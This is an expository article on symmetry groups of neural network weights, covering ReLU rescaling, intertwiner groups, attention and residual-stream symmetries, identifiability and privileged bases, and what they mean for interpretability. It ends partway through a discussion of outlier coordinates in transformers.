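# Symmetry groups in neural networks and their use for interpretability

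## What is a symmetry of a neural network, and why does it matter for reading one?

A symmetry of a neural network is a change to the network that preserves some property of it. In most of the literature, the change is to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the property is the function the network computes, meaning its output on every possible input. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. This matters for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Researchers who read a network's weights and internal signals need to know which features belong to the computation and which belong only to the way that particular copy of the network represents it. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, makes this distinction exact.

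### A network with two neurons

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the problem. It computes

y = W₂ σ(W₁ x),

where x is a list of input numbers and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one neuron in the hidden layer, and the matching column of W₂ holds that neuron's outgoing weights. The product W₁x contains one number per neuron, its preactivation. The activation function σ turns each preactivation into an activation, and W₂ combines the activations into the output. In what follows σ is ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Practical networks also add a constant, the bias, to each preactivation, but biases transform along with the incoming weights and raise no new issue.

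Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A has incoming weights (2, 2) and outgoing weight 1, and neuron B has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 5. We can rewrite the network by listing B before A and also multiplying B's incoming weights by 10 while dividing its outgoing weight by 10.

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron: incoming; outgoing | A: (2, 2); 1 | B: (10, −10); 0.5 |
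| Second neuron: incoming; outgoing | B: (1, −1); 5 | A: (2, 2); 1 |
| Input (3, 1): preactivations | 8, 2 | 20, 8 |
| Input (3, 1): activations | 8, 2 | 20, 8 |
| Input (3, 1): output | 1·8 + 5·2 = **18** | 0.5·20 + 1·8 = **18** |
| Input (1, 3): preactivations | 8, −2 | −20, 8 |
| Input (1, 3): activations | 8, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Input (1, 3): output | 1·8 + 5·0 = **8** | 0.5·0 + 1·8 = **8** |

The outputs agree on every other input too. The order in which W₂ sums the neurons doesn't affect the result, and ReLU(10z) equals 10·ReLU(z), so the smaller outgoing weight cancels the factor of ten. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) states the same rule for any single neuron and any positive factor c. The rule fails for negative factors because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

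### Groups, actions and orbits

One matrix describes both alterations. Let g = [0, 10; 1, 0], with the semicolon separating the rows. The rewritten network has gW₁ in place of W₁ and W₂g⁻¹ in place of W₂. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) has a one-line proof that reordering neurons preserves the function, and the same line covers g:

W₂g⁻¹ σ(gW₁x) = W₂g⁻¹g σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

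The first step requires that σ(gz) = gσ(z) for every z. This limits g to certain matrices, which depend on the activation function σ.

A group is a set of transformations that contains the composition of any two of its members, the inverse of each, and the transformation that does nothing. Composition must also be associative, which is always true for transformations. The matrices that reorder the two neurons and multiply them by positive factors form a group because the product of any two is another such matrix, each has an inverse of the same kind, and the identity matrix is among them. The order of composition can matter, since swapping the neurons and then scaling the first one by 10 scales a different neuron than scaling the first one and then swapping.

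A group action is a rule by which each element of a group transforms some object, such that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying the single element gh. On the weights, the rule is g·(W₂, W₁) = (W₂g⁻¹, gW₁). Applying h and then g turns W₂ into W₂h⁻¹g⁻¹, which equals W₂(gh)⁻¹, as required. A parameter symmetry is a group action on the weights that leaves the output the same on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) define a functional symmetry this way in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

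The orbit of a network is the set of all networks its symmetry group can turn it into. The two-neuron network has six weights, so it is a point in a six-dimensional space. Its orbit under swaps and positive rescalings consists of two separate two-dimensional sheets, one for each ordering of the neurons. Every point on either sheet computes the same function, but two networks can also compute the same function when no combination of swaps and rescalings turns one into the other.

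A quantity is invariant if it stays the same under every transformation in the group. The output is invariant here, and so is the amount each neuron contributes to it. On input (3, 1), A contributes 8 and B contributes 10 in both versions. A map is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a fixed, predictable way. The map from weights to activations is equivariant, since applying g to the weights also applies g to the activation vector, turning (8, 2) into (20, 8). *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) extends the term "equivariant" to weight changes that alter the function predictably, such as tripling both outgoing weights, which triples the output for every input.

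### Weights, inputs and the observer's coordinates

People in this area use "symmetry" for at least two different things. A third operation looks the same when written down, but it changes nothing in the network.

The swap and rescaling above act on the weights. They come from the architecture and the activation function, so they preserve what the network computes whatever values the weights have. We therefore can't learn anything about what a network has learned from the fact that it has these symmetries.

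A network can also have symmetries under transformations of its inputs. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with images. An object's category does not depend on its position in the picture, so a classifier should be invariant to shifts. A convolutional layer is instead equivariant, meaning that shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. Which transformations count depends on the task, since a mirrored tissue slide is still the same tissue, whereas a mirrored road sign may mean something else. In the two-neuron network, exchanging the inputs 3 and 1 changes the output from 18 to 8, so the exchange is not a symmetry of that function. Adding a third neuron C with incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weight 5 makes it one. Inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) then produce activations (8, 2, 0) and (8, 0, 2), with output 18 both times. The output is invariant, and the hidden layer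 is equivariant because its last two activations swap. This symmetry depends on these particular weights, so finding it shows that this network's output does not depend on the order of its inputs.

An observer who records the activation vector (8, 2) may also multiply it by any invertible matrix and study the result. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into roughly (7.1, −4.2), but the network is unchanged and still outputs 18. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses one symbol for the raw activations and another for the representation that an analyst obtains by mapping them into a chosen basis. Descrambling, a method that searches a group of matrices for a readable view of a hidden layer, also changes only the observer's representation.

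Such a rotation differs from a parameter symmetry, although both involve multiplying by a matrix and later by its inverse. If we apply the same 45-degree rotation R to the weights, replacing W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂R⁻¹, the outputs on the two inputs change from 18 and 8 to 30 and 18. ReLU now cuts off negative values along different axes, and R⁻¹ cannot restore the lost values. Without ReLU, R⁻¹ would cancel R exactly.

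Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, took a trained image classifier and multiplied the weights of one layer by either a random reordering with positive rescaling or a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The reorderings and rescalings reduced accuracy significantly less than the rotations. This is consistent with the algebra, because later layers can exactly undo a reordering or a positive rescaling, but no matrix can undo a random rotation on all possible inputs after ReLU.

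### What the freedom does to an explanation

Suppose an analyst inspects the original two-neuron network on input (3, 1) and reports that A is more active than B, 8 against 2. In the rewritten copy, which computes the same function, B is more active, 20 against 8, so the analyst's report depends on the coordinates of one copy. A report that B supplies 10 of the 18 units of output is true of both copies. Parameter symmetry poses this problem for interpretability in general. If a statement is true at some points on an orbit and false at others, its truth depends on the coordinates chosen and not only on the computation.

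The problem first caused clear trouble outside interpretability. A popular hypothesis held that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat minimum, a region of weight space where the error stays low if the weights change slightly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) took a ReLU network, multiplied one layer's weights by a positive number α and divided the next layer's by α. This didn't change the network's function, or therefore its performance on new data, but it could make a standard measure of sharpness arbitrarily large, so flatness defined this way cannot by itself explain generalisation.

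Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, required that attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, give the same scores for any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods then in use, did not meet this requirement. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that weights and activations themselves give an obscured view of a network, and proposed looking for representations that do not vary with the choice of weights.

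A claim can be invariant without explaining anything. For example, "the network has one output" is true along the whole orbit. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter notion, identifiability, which requires a quantity to be constant across all hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish and to differ between those it can.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much symmetries can change a layer's representation without changing the network's function. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often summarise a layer by a table of inner products between its activation vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlate that table with one from another network or a brain. Theiss and colleagues studied networks with a single hidden layer. Besides swaps and rescalings, they allowed the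 insertion of extra neurons that duplicate existing ones or have no net effect on the output. For ReLU, given a wide enough layer and test inputs in general position (no more of them than the input dimension plus one), these changes can bring the correlation with any reference table arbitrarily close to +1 or −1 while leaving the function unchanged. They also tested small networks on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six distinct two-neuron solutions, in two families that compute different functions. When these networks were enlarged, versions of the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables, and versions of different functions could have highly correlated ones.

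But a trained network is one point on its orbit, and a known rule may have determined which point. Theiss and colleagues show that always choosing the version with the smallest sum of squared weights makes the table unique at any width, under certain conditions that all six XOR solutions meet. For neuron B, with its incoming weights multiplied by c and its outgoing weight divided by c, the sum is 2c² + 25/c², which is smallest at c ≈ 1.88. So a coordinate-dependent statement may still be well defined if the analyst states which rule fixes the coordinates. Whether ordinary training follows such a rule closely enough has to be tested separately.

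Some questions are also about the copy rather than the function. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026), which concerns systems that take network weights as input, points out that the target determines which symmetries a reader should respect, and gives sensitivity to parameter changes as an example. Adding 0.1 to B's outgoing weight raises the output on (3, 1) by 0.2 in the original network but by 2 in the rewritten one. This difference matters to an engineer who plans to round the weights to save memory.

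### Singular values and principal components

Two standard tools for choosing coordinates recur throughout this subject. The first, the singular value decomposition (SVD), factors a matrix into a set of mutually perpendicular input directions, a set of mutually perpendicular output directions, and singular values, which give the factor by which the matrix stretches each input direction.

The original network and its rewritten copy compute the same function, but correct decompositions of their first-layer weights lead to different conclusions about what the layer mostly measures. In the original, W₁ = [2, 2; 1, −1], the input direction (1, 1) has gain 2.83 and feeds only neuron A, while (1, −1) has gain 1.41 and feeds only neuron B. Judging by these gains, the layer would seem to mostly measure the sum of its inputs. In the rewritten copy, (1, 1) still has gain 2.83 but (1, −1) has gain 14.1,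 so the layer would seem to mostly measure the difference.

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies to recorded data instead of weights. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, introduces it with a ball on a spring that three cameras film from arbitrary angles. The cameras yield six numbers per frame for a motion along one line, and the axes of those six numbers reflect only where the cameras stood. PCA looks for the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Suppose two neurons, recorded on four inputs, give these activations after subtraction of each neuron's mean: (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3), (−3, −1). Each neuron has variance 5, and their covariance, the average product of the two readings, is 3. The covariance matrix is therefore

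C = [5, 3; 3, 5].

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C only stretches. They are (1, 1), with variance 8, and (1, −1), with variance 2, so the first carries 80 per cent of the total variance. Applying SVD to the centred data gives the same result. *Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis* (Wall, Rechtsteiner and Rocha, 2003) describes this relation for gene-expression measurements. With the four readings as columns, the output directions are the principal components, and dividing the squared singular values, 32 and 8, by the number of readings gives the variances.

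If the observer rotates the axes, the components rotate with the data and the variances remain 8 and 2. But a function-preserving change to a ReLU network can also multiply the first neuron's activations by 10, which changes C to [500, 30; 30, 5]. The first component then lies within four degrees of that neuron's axis and carries more than 99 per cent of the variance. Shlens lists as an assumption of PCA that directions of large variance are the interesting ones, but in a network they need not be. If the change instead divided neuron B's incoming weights by 10 in the worked example, its activation would vary only between 0 and 0.2 across the two inputs. With an outgoing weight of 50, that variation would still account for the entire difference between outputs of 18 and 8.

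## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

The reordering and rescaling of ReLU neurons follow from a rule that works for any activation function. Take one hidden layer again, this time with its biases: y = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Suppose two invertible matrices A and B satisfy

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z.

Then we can multiply the incoming weights and biases by A and the outgoing weights by B⁻¹ without changing the output:

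W₂B⁻¹σ(AW₁x + Ab₁) + b₂ = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

In the two-neuron example A and B were the same matrix g, but they can differ. If σ squares its input, tripling a neuron's incoming weights multiplies its activation by nine, so its outgoing weights must be divided by nine. In a deeper network each hidden layer has its own pair of matrices. Godfrey and colleagues prove by induction on depth that replacing each Wᵢ by AᵢWᵢBᵢ₋₁⁻¹ preserves the function.

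### Intertwiner groups

Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all matrices A that have a matching B the intertwiner group of σ. It is a group because A₁A₂ matches B₁B₂, and A⁻¹ matches B⁻¹. Substituting the standard basis vectors (1, 0, …), (0, 1, …), … for x in σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ acts on each entry and I is the identity matrix. If σ(I) is invertible, as it is for every function below, then A determines B through the formula B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹.

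| Activation function | Allowed A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(z) = z | Any invertible matrix: GL(n) | A |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Reorderings | A |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Reorderings | A |
| tanh | Reorderings with sign flips | A |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reorderings with positive rescaling | A |
| Gaussian, proportional to exp(−z²/2) | Reorderings with sign flips | A with its minus signs removed |
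| Power, zᵈ with d ≥ 2 | Reorderings with any non-zero rescaling | A with each entry raised to the power d |

The tanh row comes from the survey by Zhao and colleagues and the others from Godfrey and colleagues.

Apart from the identity, every function in the table allows only a reordering combined with a separate factor for each neuron. A short calculation explains why. Differentiating σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to zⱼ gives, for each row i,

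σ′((Az)ᵢ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(zⱼ).

Suppose row i of A had non-zero entries in two columns, j and k. Changing zₖ alone would then change (Az)ᵢ on the left but nothing on the right. Both sides could stay equal only if σ′ were constant, which would make σ a straight line. So any activation function that isn't a straight line prevents neurons from mixing, and its exact shape determines only which factors are allowed. This argument requires σ to be differentiable except at finitely many points.

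It also assumes that σ acts on each neuron separately. Zhao and colleagues list a "radial" activation, which rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends only on its length and so allows every rotation and reflection. They also list batch normalisation, which divides each neuron's preactivation by its standard deviation over a batch. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor then leaves the function unchanged, with no compensating change in the next layer.

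The table covers only linear changes, but biases make others possible. A sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so no matrix B can undo a sign flip. But if we negate a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and add its old outgoing weights to the next layer's bias, the function stays the same. Rescaling a GELU neuron is only approximately a symmetry, even though GELU closely resembles ReLU except near zero. For preactivations with a standard normal distribution, Godfrey and colleagues find that the typical gap between GELU(λz) and λ·GELU(z) approaches about 0.127λ for large λ.

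### ReLU with two neurons

Five inputs are enough to prove the table's entry for a layer of two ReLU neurons. Let A = [a, b; c, d] be invertible and suppose ReLU(Az) = B·ReLU(z) for every z.

- At z = (−1, 0) the right side is zero and the left side is ReLU(−a, −c), so neither a nor c is negative. The input (0, −1) shows the same for b and d.
- At z = (1, 0) the left side is (a, c) and the right side is the first column of B. The input (0, 1) gives the second column, so B = A.
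- At z = (1, −1) the right side is again (a, c), but the left side is (max(0, a − b), max(0, c − d)). If a and b were both positive, max(0, a − b) would be smaller than a. So one of them is zero, and so is one of c and d.

Because A is invertible, each row must have exactly one positive entry, and these two entries must be in different columns. This leaves [a, 0; 0, d], which rescales the neurons, and [0, b; c, 0], which swaps and rescales them. Both preserve the function, as the previous section showed.

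A hidden layer of 256 neurons has 256! orderings, about 10⁵⁰⁷. With ReLU, each ordering also has a 256-dimensional family of rescalings. Tanh has no continuous symmetry, but its 2²⁵⁶ patterns of sign flips raise the number of equivalent weight settings to about 10⁵⁸⁴.

Godfrey and colleagues' retraining experiment from the previous section tested the ReLU entry on a five-layer convolutional network that correctly classified about 87 per cent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They drew the rescaling factors from a lognormal distribution, repeated the test with ten random seeds, and called the accuracy that retraining failed to recover the "rotation penalty". The penalty was smaller for intertwiners, which shows that gradient descent gets closer to full recovery when an exact remedy exists. The algebra alone shows that the remedy is exact, and one could confirm this without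 retraining by applying B⁻¹ to the next layer's weights.

### Attention heads

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have much more continuous freedom, because some of their weight matrices meet with no activation function between them. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector x. In an attention head, each position gathers information from other positions. Three matrices turn each vector into a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The score between positions m and n is the inner product of one's query with the other's key:

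(W_Q xₘ) · (W_K xₙ) = xₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xₙ.

The softmax function turns position m's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the model's full width.

An attention head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Replacing W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves this product unchanged for any matrix A in GL(d), where d is the head's width, because Aᵀ cancels with its inverse. For example, a query (3, 1) and a key (2, 4) have the score 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. With A = [1, 1; 0, 1], the query becomes (4, 1), the key becomes (2, 2), and the score is still 4·2 + 1·2 = 10. The first coordinate contributes 6 of the 10 units before the change and 8 after it, so the split between coordinates is not a property of the function the head computes.

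The value and output matrices have the same symmetry. Attention averages the value vectors linearly, so replacing W_V by CW_V and W_O by W_O C⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any C in GL(d). The model adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the redundant dimensions in the query and key weights. For a head of width d in a model of width E, these weights have 2dE dimensions, d² of which have no effect on the function. With a single head as wide as the model, half of the dimensions are redundant. With H heads of width E/H, the fraction is 1/(2H), or about 4 per cent for 12 heads. Morrow suggests that multi-head attention may owe part of its success to having fewer redundant dimensions. This remains a conjecture, because changing the number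 of heads also changes which functions the layer can compute.

The redundancy also does not let us delete one of the two matrices by setting W_Q = W_K. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) shows that the scores then become symmetric, so token m attends to n with the same score as n to m, and no token can have a negative score with itself.

Some biases are redundant too. Adding a constant vector b to every key changes all of position m's attention scores by the same amount, (W_Q xₘ)·b, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

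Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes most of the query-key freedom. RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xₘᵀW_Qᵀ R W_K xₙ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between m and n. Aᵀ and its inverse are now on opposite sides of R, so they cancel only if A commutes with R at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the surviving matrices act on each pair separately, by a block of the form [a, −b; b, a], which rotates and rescales the pair. For a head of width 64, the query-key freedom drops from 64² = 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value-output freedom is unchanged because RoPE does not rotate the values. The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position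 vector to the input, does not reduce either freedom.

Tran and colleagues infer that RoPE makes attention more expressive. Their count supports this in the sense that fewer parameters are redundant, so the family of functions has more independent dimensions. This doesn't imply that attention with RoPE can compute everything that attention without it can.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a way to use these groups to store language models at lower numerical precision. The method rotates a model's internal coordinates so that no single coordinate has extreme values. It rotates values but not queries and keys, because RoPE leaves only one free angle per pair of coordinates, which is too few to help. In grouped-query attention, which many models use, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so they must also share the same value rotation.

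### The residual stream

A transformer's residual stream carries one vector per position from layer to layer. Each attention or feed-forward block reads the stream through a matrix and adds its result back in. We can rotate the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q if we multiply every matrix that writes to it, including the table that turns tokens into vectors, by Q on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the right. Rotation preserves the additions because Qx + Qy = Q(x + y). Every block must use the same Q because the stream also carries each block's input to the next block. Godfrey and colleagues note the same restriction for image networks with residual connections.

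Normalisation, which each block applies to the stream before reading it, is the only obstacle to transforming the stream by any invertible matrix. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation or reflection Q preserves length, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x). A general invertible matrix stretches some vectors more than others, so it changes the divisor by a different factor for different vectors, and no fixed matrix can correct for this. Normalisation therefore reduces the stream's symmetry group from GL(n) to O(n), where n is the stream's width.

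In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, notes that unequal gains do not commute with a general rotation, so the symmetry is only approximate when Qᵀ is the only compensation. Suppose the normalised vector is (1, 1) and the gains are 2 and 1, so the next matrix reads (2, 1). If we rotate the stream by 90 degrees, the vector becomes (−1, 1), the gains turn it into (−2, 1), and rotating back gives (1, 2) instead of (2, 1). Multiplying the gains into the reading matrices and then setting every gain to one preserves the function, and any rotation applied afterwards is an exact symmetry.

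LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and many other models use, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales. Only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place commute with this subtraction. For a stream of width 768, that leaves 293,761 of the 294,528 dimensions of rotation. A slight change to the architecture recovers the rest. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) rewrites LayerNorm as a subtraction of the mean followed by RMSNorm, then absorbs the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the gains into those that read from it. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) treats the symmetry as a gauge symmetry, the physics term for a redundancy in the mathematical description of a system, and concludes that the usual form of transformers removes this redundancy only in part.

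The feed-forward blocks contain an activation function, so the table applies to their hidden neurons. With GELU, only reorderings are left.

In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) connect these rotations to training with an optimiser that takes each step in a rotated coordinate system. It trained language models with up to 8 billion active parameters 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, the standard method. They hypothesise that the gain comes from the rotational symmetries of the stream and of the query-key pairs, but the speed-up alone does not establish this.

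### Are the lists complete?

Each symmetry described so far changes the weights without changing the function. The converse question is whether two networks that compute the same function must differ only by one of these symmetries. If so, the function determines the weights up to the known symmetry group, and the weights are called identifiable up to that group.

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, and neither has more neurons than the function requires, they differ only in the order of their hidden neurons and by sign flips. Charles Fefferman extended this in 1994 to tanh networks of any depth, under conditions that almost all weights satisfy. Such conditions exclude special cases like duplicate neurons, whose outgoing weights can change without affecting the function as long as their sum stays the same.

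Some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond reordering neurons and positive rescaling. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that if no layer is wider than the one before it, there are ReLU networks whose function determines their weights up to these two operations. Their proof does not show that a typical trained network has this property. Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick studied the additional symmetries in 2023 and called them "hidden symmetries". In their experiments on networks with random initial weights, hidden symmetries became more common with depth and rarer with width.

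Some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. Suppose two neurons in a second hidden layer have incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, 1) and no biases. The first layer's ReLU activations are never negative, so these neurons' preactivations aren't either. The second ReLU therefore acts as the identity on this pair, and the identity's intertwiner group includes mixing. We can replace the second neuron with the sum of the two, which has incoming weights (4, 3), and change the outgoing weights from v₁ and v₂ to v₁ − v₂ and v₂. The output stays the same on every input, though no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. Whether a ReLU network has such a symmetry depends on the values of its weights, so an analyst can't determine this from the architecture alone.

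The symmetries of attention layers are almost fully known. Tran and colleagues prove, for attention with and without RoPE, that two layers computing the same function differ only by the transformations described above. The main conditions, which almost all weights meet, are that every matrix has full rank and that no two heads compute the same scores. If two heads did compute the same scores, some of one head's output could be shifted to the other without changing the function, just as with duplicate neurons.

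Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the same groups are maximal under similar conditions. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. This count is consistent with a model that has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of width 64, where the query-key and value-output pairs contribute 2 · 64² · 144 = 1,179,648 dimensions. Wang and Wang also transformed pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from these groups preserved the outputs to machine precision, while transformations outside them caused large errors.

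Wang and Wang give the symmetry group of a whole model as the product of its layers' groups. Taken literally, this leaves out changes that act on all layers together, such as reordering the residual stream's coordinates throughout the model, which also preserve the function, so their result is better read as complete once those coordinates are fixed. Tran and colleagues write that they know of no complete characterisation of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

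Researchers have also begun to search for symmetries automatically. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) relax the definition so that a transformation may depend on a batch of inputs and must preserve the loss (the measure of error) only on that batch. The two-neuron network from the previous section has such a symmetry for the single input (3, 1), where neurons A and B have activations 8 and 2. Changing their outgoing weights from 1 and 5 to 2 and 1 keeps the output at 18, but the same change raises the output on the input (1, 3) from 8 to 16.

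The general construction works for k inputs and more than k hidden neurons. We choose k neurons whose activations on the k inputs form an invertible matrix, change the other neurons' weights as we like, and solve a linear system to find outgoing weights for the chosen k that restore the original outputs on those inputs. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for smooth activation functions, these changes form a group action. They also prove that a broad class of output-preserving changes can be split into steps that each alter at most k + 1 neurons, so we can search a large network in small pieces.

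They search for symmetries by training an auxiliary network, which produces the transformed weights, and a set of matrices that generate the group. Training penalises any change in the loss as the weights begin to move, and any mismatch between two successive moves and the single move that should equal them. They report finding nonlinear symmetries in several architectures, including pretrained transformers. The learned symmetries are approximate because the penalties become small but don't reach zero, but they prove bounds on the resulting errors.

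There are far more of these symmetries than exact ones. A GELU layer with 256 neurons, 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 28,160 weights and no known continuous symmetry that holds on every input. On a batch of 50 inputs, the construction gives it a 22,660-dimensional family of symmetries. Agreement on a small sample of inputs is therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same weights, even after allowing for every exact symmetry.

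## Does a hidden layer have preferred axes?

Researchers often study a hidden layer one neuron at a time, for example by collecting the images that activate each neuron most. This makes sense only if the layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture or training treats the neurons' coordinate axes differently from other directions.

If a layer's symmetry group includes rotations, each neuron of a rotated copy is a mixture of the original neurons, and the network's function gives us no reason to prefer either set as axes. If the group allows only reordering and rescaling, every version of the layer contains the same neurons, differing only in order and scale.

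### What the ReLU group singles out

Godfrey and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about rays. A ray is all non-negative multiples of a vector, so the ray through (1, 0) also contains (10, 0). They prove that ReLU's intertwiner group, the reorderings with positive rescaling, is exactly the stabiliser of the neuron axes' rays. The stabiliser is the set of invertible matrices that map this set of rays to itself. The matrix [0, 10; 1, 0] from the two-neuron example sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (10, 0), so it swaps the two rays. A 45-degree rotation sends (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), which is on neither ray.

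We can also recover the axes from the group. The theorem's second half says that if the whole group maps some finite set of rays to itself, every ray in the set points along an axis, in the positive or negative direction. For example, the ray through (1, 1) cannot belong to such a set, because rescaling the first neuron by 2, 3, 4 and so on sends that ray to infinitely many different rays.

This second half depends on the freedom to rescale. GELU's symmetries only reorder neurons. With two neurons, swapping them maps the pair of rays through (2, 1) and (1, 2) to itself, just as it does the pair of axes. A large symmetry group can rule out preferred axes, but GELU's small group doesn't identify them, even though GELU acts on each neuron separately.

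The theorem also does not establish whether individual neurons represent concepts. A ReLU network with random weights has the same group and special rays as a trained network of the same architecture, but its neurons do not represent learned concepts. A trained network could still represent a concept by a combination of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a possible justification for studying single neurons, and they tested it by experiment.

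### Rotating image classifiers

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned the focus on single neurons. They compared the images that most activated a single neuron with the images whose activation vectors extended furthest in a random direction. Both sets of images seemed to have recognisable themes. They judged this by eye, so the comparison could not show how often each kind of direction matches a concept.

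In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which counts such matches. It uses images in which people have marked the regions that show each of many concepts, such as lamps or striped textures. A neuron in a convolutional network has an activation at each position in the image. If the places where it is most active overlap enough with the regions marked for one concept, the neuron counts as interpretable. The same test works for any other direction in the layer.

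Bau and colleagues applied it to the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They drew a random rotation Q and moved towards it through intermediate rotations Q^α, with α = 0 for the original axes and α = 1 for the full rotation. The number of interpretable units fell as α increased. Rotation loses no information, because Qᵀ restores the original activations. The fall therefore shows that AlexNet's neurons matched the listed concepts better than random directions did.

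Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection:

| Network | ReLU on the residual output? | Interpretable units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fall |
| ResNet-50, retrained without that ReLU | No | Stay about the same |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design | No | Rise |

The symmetry argument predicts this pattern. Without the ReLU, nothing in the architecture ties the residual output to its coordinate axes, and the neurons lose their advantage. However, the comparison is limited because the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any axes, so rotation could not reduce their counts by as much. The symmetry argument also does not explain why rotation increased the count in ConvNeXt.

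### Special axes in the residual stream

A transformer's residual stream, like the residual output of the modified ResNet, has no activation function applied directly to it. Its symmetry group includes rotations, so the architecture gives little reason to expect preferred axes.

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why these outliers line up with the axes. A feature that points in a random direction contributes only about 1/√n of its size to each of n coordinates, or about 3 per cent in the 200-million-parameter model trained for the paper, whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer of this model, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of 131,072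 tokens.

To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. For the coordinates x₁, …, xₙ of one activation vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution, which has kurtosis 3. A vector with one coordinate equal to 10 and 99 equal to zero has kurtosis 98, and a random rotation typically brings it down to about 3. The trained model's activations had kurtosis far above 3, and rotating them brought it almost exactly to 3. A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, since the features' own activations could be normally distributed.

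Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the outliers. The first was LayerNorm, which is not fully symmetric under rotation. They trained a model that skipped LayerNorm's mean subtraction and used one gain for all coordinates. Its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

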